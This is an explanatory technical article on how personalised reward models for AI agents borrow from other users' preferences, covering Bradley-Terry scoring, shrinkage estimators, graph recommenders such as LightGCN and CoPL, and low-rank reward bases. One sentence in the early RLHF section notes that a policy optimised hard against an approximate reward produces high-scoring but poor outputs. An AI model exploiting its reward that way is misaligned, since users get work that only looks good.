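# How other people's behaviour enters one user's reward in collaborative preference learning

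## What a personal reward is and how other users enter it

A personal reward is a function that scores an AI agent's outputs by how much one particular user would value them. The agent is usually a large language model (a program that generates text) that can act on someone's behalf, for example by planning a journey, answering a message or choosing a product. Designers use the scores to train the agent to produce outputs that this user would rate highly. The idea combines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers have used since about 2019 to train language models on people's judgements of their outputs, with older recommender systems, which use records of what many people read or bought to predict what one person will read or buy.

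Hardly anyone gives an agent enough feedback to determine their own reward, so designers use recommender methods to fill the gaps with the choices of people who seem similar. Each person's reward then depends partly on the choices of strangers.

### From comparisons to a trained agent

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt (the user's request) and a response, and returns a single number, the score. Designers usually show a person two responses to the same prompt rather than asking for a score directly. They record which response the person prefers, then look for scores that would explain the recorded preferences.

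The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the probability that a judge prefers response *i* to response *j* as

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two scores. If one response scores 2 and the other 1, the rule predicts that the judge picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give an even chance. Adding ten points to both responses changes nothing, because only the difference enters the formula.

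Training uses the same rule to infer scores from recorded choices. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored response and 1.31 if they chose the other, and the less likely choice also produces a larger correction. After many comparisons, the scores settle at values that make the whole set of recorded choices as probable as the model allows.

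The finished reward model then supplies the target for training the policy, which is the agent's rule for producing outputs: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response. In Lambert's account the standard aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The expression on the left is the average reward of the responses *y* that the policy $\pi$ generates for prompts *x*. The rest penalises the policy for differing from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard enough against it will produce outputs that score well without being good. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy generates several responses to one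 prompt, and training makes each response more or less likely according to how its score compares with the group's average.

### Why a user's own feedback runs short

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons into one reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal reply and another prefers a casual one. A shared reward averages the two signals and scores the replies about equally. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, it therefore predicts that each user is about equally likely to choose either reply, even though both have clear preferences. The same problem arises for agents that carry out longer tasks. In *From Correctness to Preference*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for a one-day trip to Tokyo, which may call for museums for one user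 and an anime-themed route for another.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a personalised reward model as one that conditions its score on information about the user, so that the same response can receive different scores for different people. This information may be a few of the user's past comparisons included in the model's input, a short numerical summary of the user, or model parameters adjusted for that user alone. The Bradley-Terry rule stays the same, except that $r(u,i) - r(u,j)$ for user *u* replaces the difference shared by all users.

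All of these need the user's own data, meaning the comparisons, ratings or choices that user supplied, and there is seldom much of it. OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT, whose methods it reused for ChatGPT, on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that learning a separate reward for each user requires thousands of data points, which few people will provide. A flexible model fitted to a dozen answers can easily overfit, reproducing those answers but getting the next question wrong.

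Shenfeld and colleagues get the number down to between 10 and 20 answers by assuming that people's preferences share structure. They learn a small set of base reward functions from many users, and describe each new user by a set of weights on those functions:

$$r_u(x,y) = \lambda_u^1 \phi^1(x,y) + \dots + \lambda_u^J \phi^J(x,y)$$

The new user's answers determine only the weights $\lambda_u$, which are applied to base functions $\phi$ learned from everyone who answered earlier. If no combination of these functions captures one of the new user's tastes, the reward cannot include it, however carefully the user answers the questions.

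### Predicting one user from many

Collaborative filtering predicts one user's preferences from the recorded choices of other users. Its automated form goes back to *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994), a system that helped readers of Usenet, an early network of discussion boards, find articles worth their time. Readers rated articles from 1 to 5, and the system was based on the assumption that people who agreed in the past will probably agree again.

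In Resnick and colleagues' worked example, Ken has not seen an article that Meg rated high and Lee rated low. Ken's past ratings agree perfectly with Meg's and tend to be the opposite of Lee's, so both ratings count in the article's favour and Ken gets a high prediction. Nan, who had agreed with Lee to some extent, gets a lower prediction of 3.75 from the same evidence. Resnick and colleagues also remarked that a reader "need not even know whose evaluations are actually used". They meant this as a convenience, and it is one for someone choosing what to read. But when an agent acts on the prediction, it also means that the user doesn't see whose ratings influenced the decision.

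The method can use choices instead of ratings as evidence. Suppose a travel assistant has thousands of choices by other people and four by its user, Ana: a ceramics gallery, a moss garden, a noodle bar and the city's most popular observation tower. Ana asks for a plan for a free day. None of her four choices involves a tea house, but of the forty people who visited the ceramics gallery, thirty also went to one particular tea house, compared with one in fifty of all users. The assistant therefore gives that tea house a high score for Ana.

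An interaction graph stores such records as a point for every user, a point for every item, and a line wherever a user chose or rated an item. No line joins two users directly. A path links Ana to the tea house through the gallery and then another visitor. This visitor is her neighbour, meaning another user connected to her through a shared item.

To turn the graph into scores, most current methods give each user and each item an embedding, a list of numbers learned so that matching pairs score highly. The score is the inner product of the two lists, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used method that mixes embeddings along the lines of the graph before computing the score. In the first layer, Ana's embedding becomes a weighted sum of the embeddings of the places she chose. The second layer brings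 in the embeddings of the other people who chose those places. Her final embedding combines the results of these layers with her starting embedding. *CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies a related construction to users and the responses of a language model.

The weights determine how much each stranger counts. LightGCN divides every link by the square root of the number of links at either end, and following two links in succession gives neighbour *v* the following weight in the second layer of user *u*:

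$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u n_v}} \sum_{i\ \text{shared}} \frac{1}{n_i}$$

Here $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of items that the two people chose, and $n_i$ is the number of people who chose the shared item *i*. Ben made nine choices and shares only the ceramics gallery with Ana, so his weight is 1/6 × 1/40, or 1/240. Carla also made nine choices but shares only the tower, which 4,000 people visited, so her weight is 1/6 × 1/4,000, or 1/24,000. The unusual shared choice therefore counts a hundred times as much as the ordinary one, which seems right. But the tower also connects Ana to a hundred times as many people, so if everyone made about nine choices, the tower's 4,000 visitors and the gallery's 40 would have the same total weight in her second layer.

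### Borrowing and leakage

If Ana does like the tea house, her neighbours' choices helped the assistant predict something she wanted but had never told it. Suppose that most of the gallery's visitors also took a tour of the fish market at five in the morning. Ana dislikes early starts, but none of her four choices shows this, so the tour gets a high score for the same reason as the tea house did.

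The tour's undeserved score is leakage, the part of a personal reward that comes from other people and does not match what the user wants. Both conditions are necessary. If Ana books the wrong hotel by accident and the assistant learns from it, her reward is wrong, but the error is not leakage because it came from her own behaviour. If other users supply nine tenths of her reward and it fits her well, most of the reward is borrowed but very little of it is leakage.

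Because the Bradley-Terry rule depends only on differences in reward, leakage does harm when it raises some options relative to others. Suppose a reward faithful to Ana would put a late morning in the garden one point above the market tour, so she would choose the garden 73% of the time. If her neighbours' records add a point and a half to the tour and nothing to the garden, the predicted probability that she chooses the garden drops to 38%. A policy trained on that reward will favour the tour as long as nothing in Ana's own data contradicts it.

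The records alone cannot distinguish the tea house from the tour, because the same neighbours and the same arithmetic produced both scores. Ana's own judgements would settle the matter, but the system borrowed from her neighbours because it had too few of them. Outside judges are a poor substitute. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to assess personalised responses reached a Spearman correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Trained human annotators agreed with one another only moderately. Third parties gave these ratings, so the correlation does not measure leakage, but it supports the paper's view that the user receiving the response is ideally the one to judge it.

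### Five routes for other people's influence

Strangers' behaviour can turn into leakage in at least five ways.

1. The neighbours differ from the user. Two people may agree about technical articles and disagree about jokes, as Resnick and colleagues pointed out, so a good match on the recorded choices can mislead about the next one.

2. Part of the score is common to all users. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, split a collaborative score into the item mean, which is the item's average predicted score over all users, and a remainder that depends on the individual; the item mean carries nothing about Ana, yet it counts towards her reward.

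3. The neighbours copied their choices from somebody else. Many people go up the tower because everyone goes up the tower, and Zhang and colleagues accordingly treat recorded behaviour as a mixture of a person's own interests and conformity.

4. The agent's actions come back as data. People choose among the things that an agent shows them, and if designers train the next version on those choices, its earlier guesses pass for preferences.

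5. Somebody manipulates the records on purpose. Resnick and colleagues argued that dishonest raters spoil their own predictions, but that is no deterrent to a hotel owner who opens fifty accounts, has them visit the right galleries, and then has them all book the hotel.

One route can also lead into another. The owner's false bookings raise the hotel's average score, so the assistant suggests it to more people. Some genuine travellers accept the suggestion, and their bookings enter the graph as ordinary choices. If the operator later finds and deletes the fifty accounts, the genuine bookings they caused will remain.

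## Deciding how much to borrow from other users

How badly any of these routes distorts Ana's reward depends on how much weight her assistant gives to other people. The assistant has only four of her choices, so ignoring other users would waste useful evidence, but relying on them entirely would ignore Ana. The usual statistical compromise is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate based on her few choices towards the average for other users. The pull weakens as the assistant observes more of her choices.

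### The shrinkage rule

Take a single preference strength: the number of points by which Ana values a late start over an early one. Call its true value $\theta$. The assistant has *n* observations of it, each equal to $\theta$ plus random noise of variance $s^2$, so the error in their mean $\bar{x}$ has variance $s^2/n$. Across all users, the true strengths vary around an average $\mu$ with variance $t^2$. The assistant mixes the two sources:

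$$\hat{\theta} = (1-B)\,\bar{x} + B\,\mu$$

Here *B* is the borrowed weight. For a user whose true value lies a distance *d* from the average, the expected squared error is

$$(1-B)^2\,\frac{s^2}{n} + B^2 d^2$$

The left-hand term comes from noise in the user's own data. The right-hand term comes from the pull towards people who differ from the user, which is leakage. The designer doesn't know *d* for any one person, but the average of $d^2$ over all users is $t^2$. Putting $t^2$ in its place and setting the derivative with respect to *B* to zero gives

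$$B = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n\,t^2}$$

With $s^2 = 1$ and $t^2 = 0.25$, *B* is 0.5 at four observations, 0.2 at sixteen and about 0.04 at a hundred. The user's own data and the group average have equal weight when the number of observations equals $s^2/t^2$, which is 4 here.

Suppose the average user is indifferent between late and early starts, while Ana prefers the late one by one point and so would choose it 73% of the time. After four observations, the estimate of her preference will average 0.5 points, which predicts that she will choose the late start 62% of the time. After sixteen, it will average 0.8 points, which predicts 69%.

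The rule goes back to Charles Stein, who showed in the 1950s that separate averages are not the best way to estimate several quantities at once. In 1961 he and Willard James gave a shrinkage formula that has a lower expected total squared error than separate averages whenever there are at least three quantities, whatever their true values. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) write the weight as $D/(A+D)$, where *D* is the variance of one case's own estimate and *A* is the variance between cases. Substituting $s^2/n$ for *D* and $t^2$ for *A* gives the rule above.

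This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates $\mu$ and $t^2$ from the data. Suppose each user has four observations and the variance of the users' means is 0.5. If noise contributes 0.25 of that variance, the estimate of $t^2$ is the remaining 0.25.

The formula is an approximation for personal rewards because comparisons between responses are choices rather than numerical measurements. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, note that the formula behaves in much the same way for choice data.

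### Who gains and who loses

Borrowing helps a particular user only if the expected error above is smaller than $s^2/n$, the error from own data alone. Substituting the formula for *B* and rearranging gives the condition

$$d < \sqrt{2t^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}}$$

With four observations, the break-even distance is 0.87, or 1.73 population standard deviations. If preferences follow a normal distribution, about 8% of users are further than this from the average and would do better without any borrowing. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of data, and the error for a user who, like Ana, is one point (two standard deviations) from the average.

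| Own observations | Borrowed weight | Error, own data only | Average error with borrowing | Error for a user one point from average | Users who lose by borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.680 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.313 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 11% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 15% |

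With one observation, even Ana gains from borrowing, because her own data are so noisy. As data accumulate, more people fall outside the break-even distance, although each of them eventually loses very little. For someone like Ana, the proportional loss peaks at eight observations, where borrowing raises the expected error by a third. Liu and Zhang found a similar pattern in yogurt purchases. Their alternative outperformed standard shrinkage most for shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases. They say this is the range in which shrinkage towards a normal population most distorts the estimates for atypical consumers.

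### What an average score hides

With four observations, borrowing halves the average error but raises Ana's by a quarter. A designer who looks only at the average will see a clear success. The same can happen outside this example because the rule minimises total error, so small reductions for many people can outweigh a large increase for one.

Bradley Efron simulates shrinkage in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, a chapter of *Large-Scale Inference* (2010). Nine of the ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Across a thousand runs, shrinkage cut the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved the estimate for each of the nine, but it nearly doubled the error for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04.

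Preference data can contain users who are just as atypical. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared a majority vote with the preferences of each of eight simulated users. The vote matched one user's preferences on 93% of comparisons but another's on only 33%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. They recommend reporting accuracy for each user as well as the average.

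A weaker safeguard is to average within groups before averaging across them. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a personalised reward model with an accuracy of 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% when every persona group counts equally. The small gap is evidence that large groups do not dominate the result, but it does not show how accurate the model is for an unusual person within a group.

### Choosing whose average to use

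Most collaborative methods borrow only from chosen neighbours. In the formula, $\mu$ then becomes the neighbours' average and $t^2$ the variance of true preferences around it. Suppose the assistant finds neighbours whose variance is 0.0625, a quarter of the population's. With four observations, *B* rises to 0.8 and the average error falls from 0.125 to 0.05, if Ana really belongs among them.

The greater weight also increases the error from a wrong choice of neighbours. The break-even distance falls from 0.87 to 0.61. If the neighbours' average is one point away from Ana, her expected error is 0.65, compared with 0.25 from her own data alone and 0.31 if the assistant had shrunk her estimate towards an equally distant average of everyone.

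A small neighbourhood adds error. With ten neighbours who each supplied four observations, the uncertainty in their average raises the expected error from 0.05 to 0.07. Neighbours who copied one another supply less evidence than the same number of independent neighbours would. The assistant also picks the neighbours using Ana's own sparse record, so the group average and her own data can err in the same direction, whereas the formula assumes that their errors are independent. If she went into the ceramics gallery only to get out of the rain, the assistant will look for neighbours among people who love ceramics, and their choices will seem to confirm that she does too.

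In his chapter, Efron poses the underlying question as "Which others?" One answer is to choose different neighbours for different purposes. In *CoPersona*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each user's history into facets such as tone or subject matter, build a separate network of similar users for each facet, and give less weight to links based on little evidence. But when a user's history contains nothing on a facet, their system finds similar users through the other facets and uses their histories to fill the gap. This is the same inference that gave Ana the tour of the fish market.

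*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) describes a method that learns a mixture of typical preference profiles from earlier users, instead of committing to one set of neighbours. Each new user starts from that mixture, and the method shifts the weights as the user makes choices. The paper tests the method on a tutoring task with students simulated by a language model, and measures regret, the gap in value between the answers shown and the student's best available answer. The method removed 44–48% of the avoidable regret that came from showing random pairs of answers.

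Puech and colleagues also describe a check for harmful borrowing. They shuffle the teaching-style labels separately for each simulated student, so earlier students' preferences carry no information about later ones. On this data, a system that borrows sensibly should do about as well as one that starts afresh with each student.

### Partial pooling in personalised rewards

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies the shrinkage rule directly to human feedback. A shared reward model scores each response, and a slope and an offset for each person, both shrunk towards the population average, convert the score into that person's predicted rating. Raj tested the method on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a public dataset of people from 75 countries who rated language-model responses from 0 to 100. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody, 23.7 with a separate conversion fitted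 to each person's own data, and 23.3 with shrinkage. For the offset, the estimated variances give a ratio $s^2/t^2$ of about 4.8, close to the 4 in the worked example.

Shrinkage beat the own-data fit for 77.3% of participants but did worse than the shared conversion for 28.1%. Based on the formula, the users in the second group are probably those near the average, although Raj treats the loss as falling on rare, extreme raters. A user exactly at the average has no error under a shared estimate, so adding their own noisy data can only increase it. In the worked example, at four observations, the 44% of users closest to the group average do worse with shrinkage than with that average. When shrinkage hurts extreme raters, it does so relative to using only their own data.

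Most of Raj's gain also doesn't affect which response an agent should prefer. Shrinking only the offset reduced error by 7.46%, compared with 8.58% for the full method, and an offset cancels when the Bradley-Terry rule subtracts one score from another. The proportion of pairs ranked correctly was 68.34% with or without shrinkage.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual differences help to predict the ranking, using PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. They split each user's reward into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. In the main Community Alignment test, removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with five comparisons each, fitting a deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The method can detect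 strong personal preferences, since it recovered those that the researchers had planted in the PRISM data, but it could have missed weaker ones or ones that its representation of the text doesn't capture.

In the formula, $t^2$ looks close to zero on these datasets, so a designer should borrow almost everything. That conflicts with Shenfeld and colleagues, who reported that, with fewer than ten answers from a new user, their weighted base functions predicted choices 10–15% better than a shared reward.

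Some of the optimism about learning from few answers came from a bug. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported high accuracy for a similar method. When Eldagla and colleagues reran its released code, they found that it formatted chosen and rejected responses differently, so a model could tell them apart without learning any preferences. Fixing this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the reward model the method started from.

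Dong and colleagues studied the opposite case, with tens of thousands of comparisons from at most eight users per dataset. Reward models trained on each user's own data were a strong baseline, and collaborative methods improved on them by up to 6%. This modest gain is what we would expect from the formula when each user has plenty of data.

### Lowering the borrowed weight as own data arrive

For practical use the rule can take a shorter form:

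$$B = \frac{k}{k+n}, \qquad k = \frac{s^2}{t^2}$$

A designer can estimate *k* from existing users with long records, and should do so for each application because the published results disagree so much. The estimate depends on the variation being roughly normal. Raj's version of the formula predicted an 18% improvement on a dataset of five-point preference judgements, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

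The formula also needs a minimum amount of data. In Raj's tests, shrinkage did worse than the shared conversion at around three ratings per person and better from five onwards, while fits to each person's own data alone needed twenty ratings to match the shared conversion. A likely reason is that three ratings are too few to fit a slope and an offset, or to judge how noisy the ratings are. A reasonable starting rule is therefore to use the group average alone until the user has supplied five observations, and then to give it a weight of $k/(k+n)$. With *k* = 4, that weight is 0.44 at five observations, 0.2 at sixteen and 0.1 at thirty-six.

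To protect unusual users, the designer can also limit how far borrowing moves an estimate from the user's own data. Efron and Morris tested such a cap on the batting averages of 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 attempts to predict the rest of the season. Full shrinkage cut the total squared error by more than two thirds but badly underestimated Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter. According to Efron's chapter, Clemente began at .400 and went on to hit .346, while shrinkage predicted .294. A cap of one standard error raised the prediction to .334, and only about 10% of the overall benefit was lost. The cap helps less with people whose early records are misleading. Thurman Munson started at .178 and then hit .316, and in Efron and Morris's analysis the cap kept his estimate closer to the poor start.

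Neither measure can recover a preference that the model's shared parts cannot represent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* that sharing some parameters among users reduces the number of comparisons needed, but their guarantee includes a bias that depends on how diverse the users are.

Finally, *n* should count only observations that bear on the preference being estimated. The assistant may learn a good deal about Ana's taste in food from twenty restaurant bookings, but *n* is still zero for her preference about early starts.

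## Building a personal reward from a graph of users

The shrinkage rule sets the borrowed weight for one preference at a time, and the designer has to know which one. But an agent's reward must score any response to any request, so designers usually have a model learn people's tastes and how much to borrow from others together, from the whole interaction graph. The borrowed weight then depends on who chose what and on how the model combines embeddings, so nobody sets it directly.

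### How choices spread along the graph

LightGCN is the simplest place to see this. He and colleagues arrived at it by stripping an older graph recommender of everything except the mixing of connected embeddings. On one of their datasets, removing the extra matrices and the non-linear step from the older system raised recall, the share of users' hidden choices that turn up among the recommendations, from 0.155 to 0.174. The rule that remained is

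$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{i \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u n_i}}\, e_i^{(k)}$$

where $e^{(k)}$ is an embedding after *k* steps, $N_u$ is the set of items that user *u* chose, and $n_u$ and $n_i$ count the links of the user and the item. Items update in the same way from the users who chose them. Training adjusts only the starting embeddings.

Take three users. User *u* chose items A and B, while *v* and *w* each chose only A. After one step, *u*'s embedding is 0.41 times A's starting embedding plus 0.71 times B's, and B counts for more because nobody else chose it. The second step brings in the people behind each item:

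$$e_u^{(2)} = 0.67\,e_u^{(0)} + 0.24\,e_v^{(0)} + 0.24\,e_w^{(0)}$$

The two strangers' coefficients add up to 0.47 out of a total of 1.14, or 41%. Most of *u*'s own coefficient comes back through B, which neither stranger chose. If *u* had never chosen B, the three users would have identical records, every coefficient would be one third, and the strangers' share would be 67%.

These percentages apply only to the second layer. LightGCN's final embedding averages all the layers, including the starting embedding, which reduces the strangers' share of the coefficients on user embeddings to 22% with B and 33% without it. These shares don't capture the strangers' full influence, because the average also contains A's embedding, which training fits to the choices of *v* and *w* as well as *u*. Each embedding's effect on a score also depends on its length and direction.

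With more steps, a user's embedding depends more on other people's behaviour. In the example, the strangers' share of the coefficients rises to 53% in the fourth layer and approaches 59% as the number of layers grows. In the limit, the three users' embeddings point in the same direction and differ only in length, so every user gets the same ranking of items. The same happens in any connected graph. He and colleagues call this over-smoothing and give it as a reason not to rely on the last layer. Zhang and colleagues, who use LightGCN inside a personal reward for agents, also average the layers.

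### From the graph to a reward for new text

CoPL applies the idea to comparisons between responses. Choi and colleagues have each user compare the two responses to a few questions drawn at random from a fixed survey. In the graph, a positive edge joins the user to the preferred response and a negative edge joins the user to the rejected one, whereas LightGCN has only positive edges. Removing the negative edges lowered the graph model's accuracy from 84.8% to 72.9% in a test with two groups of users.

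Two users rarely compare the same pair. If each labels 16 pairs out of 26,000, the chance that they have one in common is about 1%. But among 10,000 users, each person shares a pair with about a hundred others on average, and chains of these overlaps connect them to many more. Suppose one user has compared *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, a second has compared *c* with *d* and *e* with *f*, and a third has compared *e* with *f* and *g* with *h*. The first and third users have no pair in common, but if each agrees with the second on the pair they share, the graph can still bring their embeddings closer together.

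Each layer updates a user's embedding by

$$e_u^{(\ell+1)} = \psi\left(W_{\text{self}}\,e_u^{(\ell)} + m_u^+ + m_u^-\right)$$

$$m_u^+ = \sum_{r \in N_u^+} \frac{W_1 e_r^{(\ell)} + W_2\,(e_r^{(\ell)} \odot e_u^{(\ell)})}{\sqrt{n_u^+ n_r^+}}$$

Here $N_u^+$ is the set of responses the user preferred, $n_u^+$ and $n_r^+$ count positive edges, $\odot$ multiplies two embeddings entry by entry, and $\psi$ is a non-linear function. The message $m_u^-$ from rejected responses has the same form but uses its own matrices. Responses collect messages from users similarly. After four layers, the score is the inner product of the user's and the response's embeddings. Training adjusts all parameters so that the scores fit the recorded comparisons under the Bradley-Terry rule.

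He and colleagues found the learned matrices and the function $\psi$ useless for recommendation. In CoPL, removing them lowered accuracy by about four points when the graph had negative edges and by less than one point when it did not. They therefore seem to help mainly by letting the model treat a rejection differently from a preference.

The graph can score only the responses that are already in it, while an agent in training keeps producing new ones. CoPL's second stage is therefore a language model that takes the text of a response and outputs a score. Choi and colleagues mostly used Gemma with two billion parameters. They kept its original weights fixed and trained small additions to them: one that applies to every user and eight "experts" that apply to some. A small gating network takes the user's embedding and picks one expert *i*, so that the change to a weight matrix is

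$$\Delta W_u = A_s B_s + w_i A_i B_i$$

The products $A_sB_s$ and $A_iB_i$ are the shared addition and the chosen expert, and $w_i$ is the strength at which the expert applies.

A user's embedding affects the score only through the gating network's choice of experts and their strengths. If the network picks the same experts for two people at every layer, the two rewards can differ only in the experts' strengths. A user's own comparisons help train these experts, along with the comparisons of everyone else for whom the network picks them.

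### A new user as a mixture of neighbours

Someone who joins after training has no embedding. CoPL builds one from a few answers, without any further training. It first collects the neighbours who preferred a response that the new user also preferred. For each neighbour, it calculates how probable the new user's answers would be if that neighbour had given them. The new embedding is a weighted sum:

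$$e_{u^*} = \sum_u w_u\, e_u, \qquad w_u \propto \prod_{(a \succ b)} P_u(a \succ b)^{1/\kappa}$$

The product runs over the new user's answers, and $P_u$ is the graph model's probability for neighbour *u*. The weights add up to one. The temperature $\kappa$ controls how strongly the method favours the best matches.

Suppose Ana prefers *a* to *b* and *e* to *f*. In Choi and colleagues' example, the graph model assigns these two preferences probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 for one neighbour, 0.7 and 0.7 for another, and 0.1 and 0.7 for a third. The products are 0.56, 0.49 and 0.07, and at a temperature of 1 the neighbours' weights are about 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. The experiments used a temperature of 0.07, which shifts much more of the weight to the best match. With the same probabilities, the best match would get 87%, the next 13% and the third almost none.

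Ana's answers thus determine who her neighbours are and how much weight each one gets, but her embedding is built entirely from theirs. Unlike in shrinkage, other users' share of the result never falls as she answers more questions, and more answers only improve the choice of neighbours. Since no weight can be negative, her embedding must also lie between the neighbours' embeddings. If none of them minds an early start, Ana's dislike of one cannot enter her embedding, no matter how many answers she gives about it.

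Her answers also have to be informative. When she compares a good response with one that nobody likes, all her neighbours get the same high probability, so the weights hardly change. If all her answers are like this, she ends up with roughly the plain average of her neighbours. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest choosing questions whose answers distinguish between people.

### What the experiments found

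The main experiments used 10,000 simulated users, split into two or four equal groups. Members of a group applied the same criterion to every pair. With two groups, the criterion was helpfulness or honesty, and each user supplied 8 labels. The four-group version added instruction following and truthfulness, and each user supplied 16 labels. To test performance on new users, Choi and colleagues added 100 simulated users with the same number of labels. The table gives the accuracy on unseen pairs with four groups and the two-billion-parameter model.

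| Method | Existing users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 56.15% | 55.65% |
| CoPL without the graph embeddings | 56.75% | – |
| Own labels only, fitted to a new embedding | – | 59.24% |
| Plain average of neighbours | – | 59.91% |
| CoPL | 62.57% | 61.62% |
| Separate reward for each true group | 61.52% | 61.33% |

The graph accounts for nearly all the gain. When the researchers replaced its embeddings with ordinary trainable ones, accuracy for existing users was barely better than with one shared reward. For new users, a plain average of neighbours gave 4.3 of the 6 points CoPL gained over the shared reward, and the weights added the rest. Even the row for own labels depends on other users, because the model that uses the fitted embedding was trained on everyone's data.

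An accuracy of 62.57% is still low for choices between two options. Most of the errors probably come from judging new text rather than from finding the right neighbours, since the graph model on its own predicted 90% of hidden comparisons between responses in the graph. Choi and colleagues suspect that their small language model misses subtle differences between responses, but a single run with a 27-billion-parameter model reached only 63.17%. In a test where one group preferred short summaries and the other long ones, a difference that is easy to detect, CoPL reached 96.58% while a single reward shared by all users stayed at chance.

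The separate reward for each true group is a weak upper limit. It scored only 73% on the summaries, even though length decides every comparison there. CoPL's small lead over it in the table therefore doesn't show that borrowing across groups works better than knowing a user's group.

The researchers also tried adding the graph's predictions to the training data, treating them as users' own labels. With four groups, accuracy fell from 62.57% to 62.26%. When they trained separate rewards for individual users on such predictions, accuracy averaged 55.30%, below that of the shared reward. The predicted preferences evidently contain errors that a reward model also learns.

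### Why identical groups favour borrowing

With four equal groups, each simulated user has 2,499 others with exactly the same taste. Together they supply 40,000 labels, each as good as one of the user's own. In the shrinkage formula, the variance around the neighbours' average is therefore zero, so that average should get a weight of 1 however much data the user has provided. The experiment tests whether the graph can find a user's group, but it cannot measure the harm from borrowing from people who merely resemble the user, because correctly matched users have identical tastes.

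One of the datasets, PersonalLLM, comes closer to that question because no two of its simulated users are the same. Each user is a random set of weights on four scoring dimensions. CoPL reached 74.85% on this dataset, compared with 62.91% for one shared reward. This is encouraging, but the random draws usually put most of a user's weight on one dimension. The expected sum of the squared weights is 0.79, where 1 would mean all the weight is on one dimension and 0.25 would mean it is spread evenly. The population is therefore close to four types with some variation around them.

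Equal group sizes help too. When the researchers reduced the truthfulness group from a quarter of the users to a tenth, its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.6%. The helpfulness group's accuracy fell by about seven points when that group was the smallest.

Real data may lack the overlaps the method needs. The participants in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two compared the same pair of responses, and a graph of their comparisons would split into disconnected parts. Choi and colleagues suggest linking responses with similar meanings instead. The choice of neighbours would then depend on which texts a language model treats as similar, which could link people who liked two similar-looking replies for different reasons.

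Even with good overlap, borrowing from other users through one overall measure of similarity is hard to check. Zhang and colleagues make this criticism when they introduce CoPersona, which uses a separate network for each facet so that a designer can see where a borrowed trait came from. CoPersona also puts short summaries of the neighbours' behaviour into the prompt as ordinary text. In CoPL, a designer can list a new user's neighbours and their weights, but can't tell which taste each neighbour contributed.

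### Sharing a few reward directions

A system can also use other users' data without a graph. Low-rank methods treat preferences as a table with a row for each user and a column for each response, where each cell holds the response's value to that user. They assume that every row is a mixture of the same few patterns. The base reward functions of Shenfeld and colleagues are patterns of this kind.

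The method learns the base functions and each user's weights from a table of which response each user preferred in each pair. It starts with singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the patterns that account for most of a table. Training then adjusts the base functions and weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Results varied much more from run to run when training started from random values. On PRISM, with 40 answers per user, using more than six base functions brought little further improvement.

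For a new user, Shenfeld and colleagues pick each question to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the weights. Fifteen questions picked this way did as well as more than 40 random ones. CoPL does not choose questions this way.

They also tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 comparisons, from which the system estimated the weights, and then chose 15 times between GPT-4o's normal reply and a personalised version. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The base functions were therefore of some use to real people, even though they came from simulated users. But nobody saw replies based on another volunteer's weights, so we cannot tell how much of the preference was for a personal fit and how much was for changes that most people would have liked.

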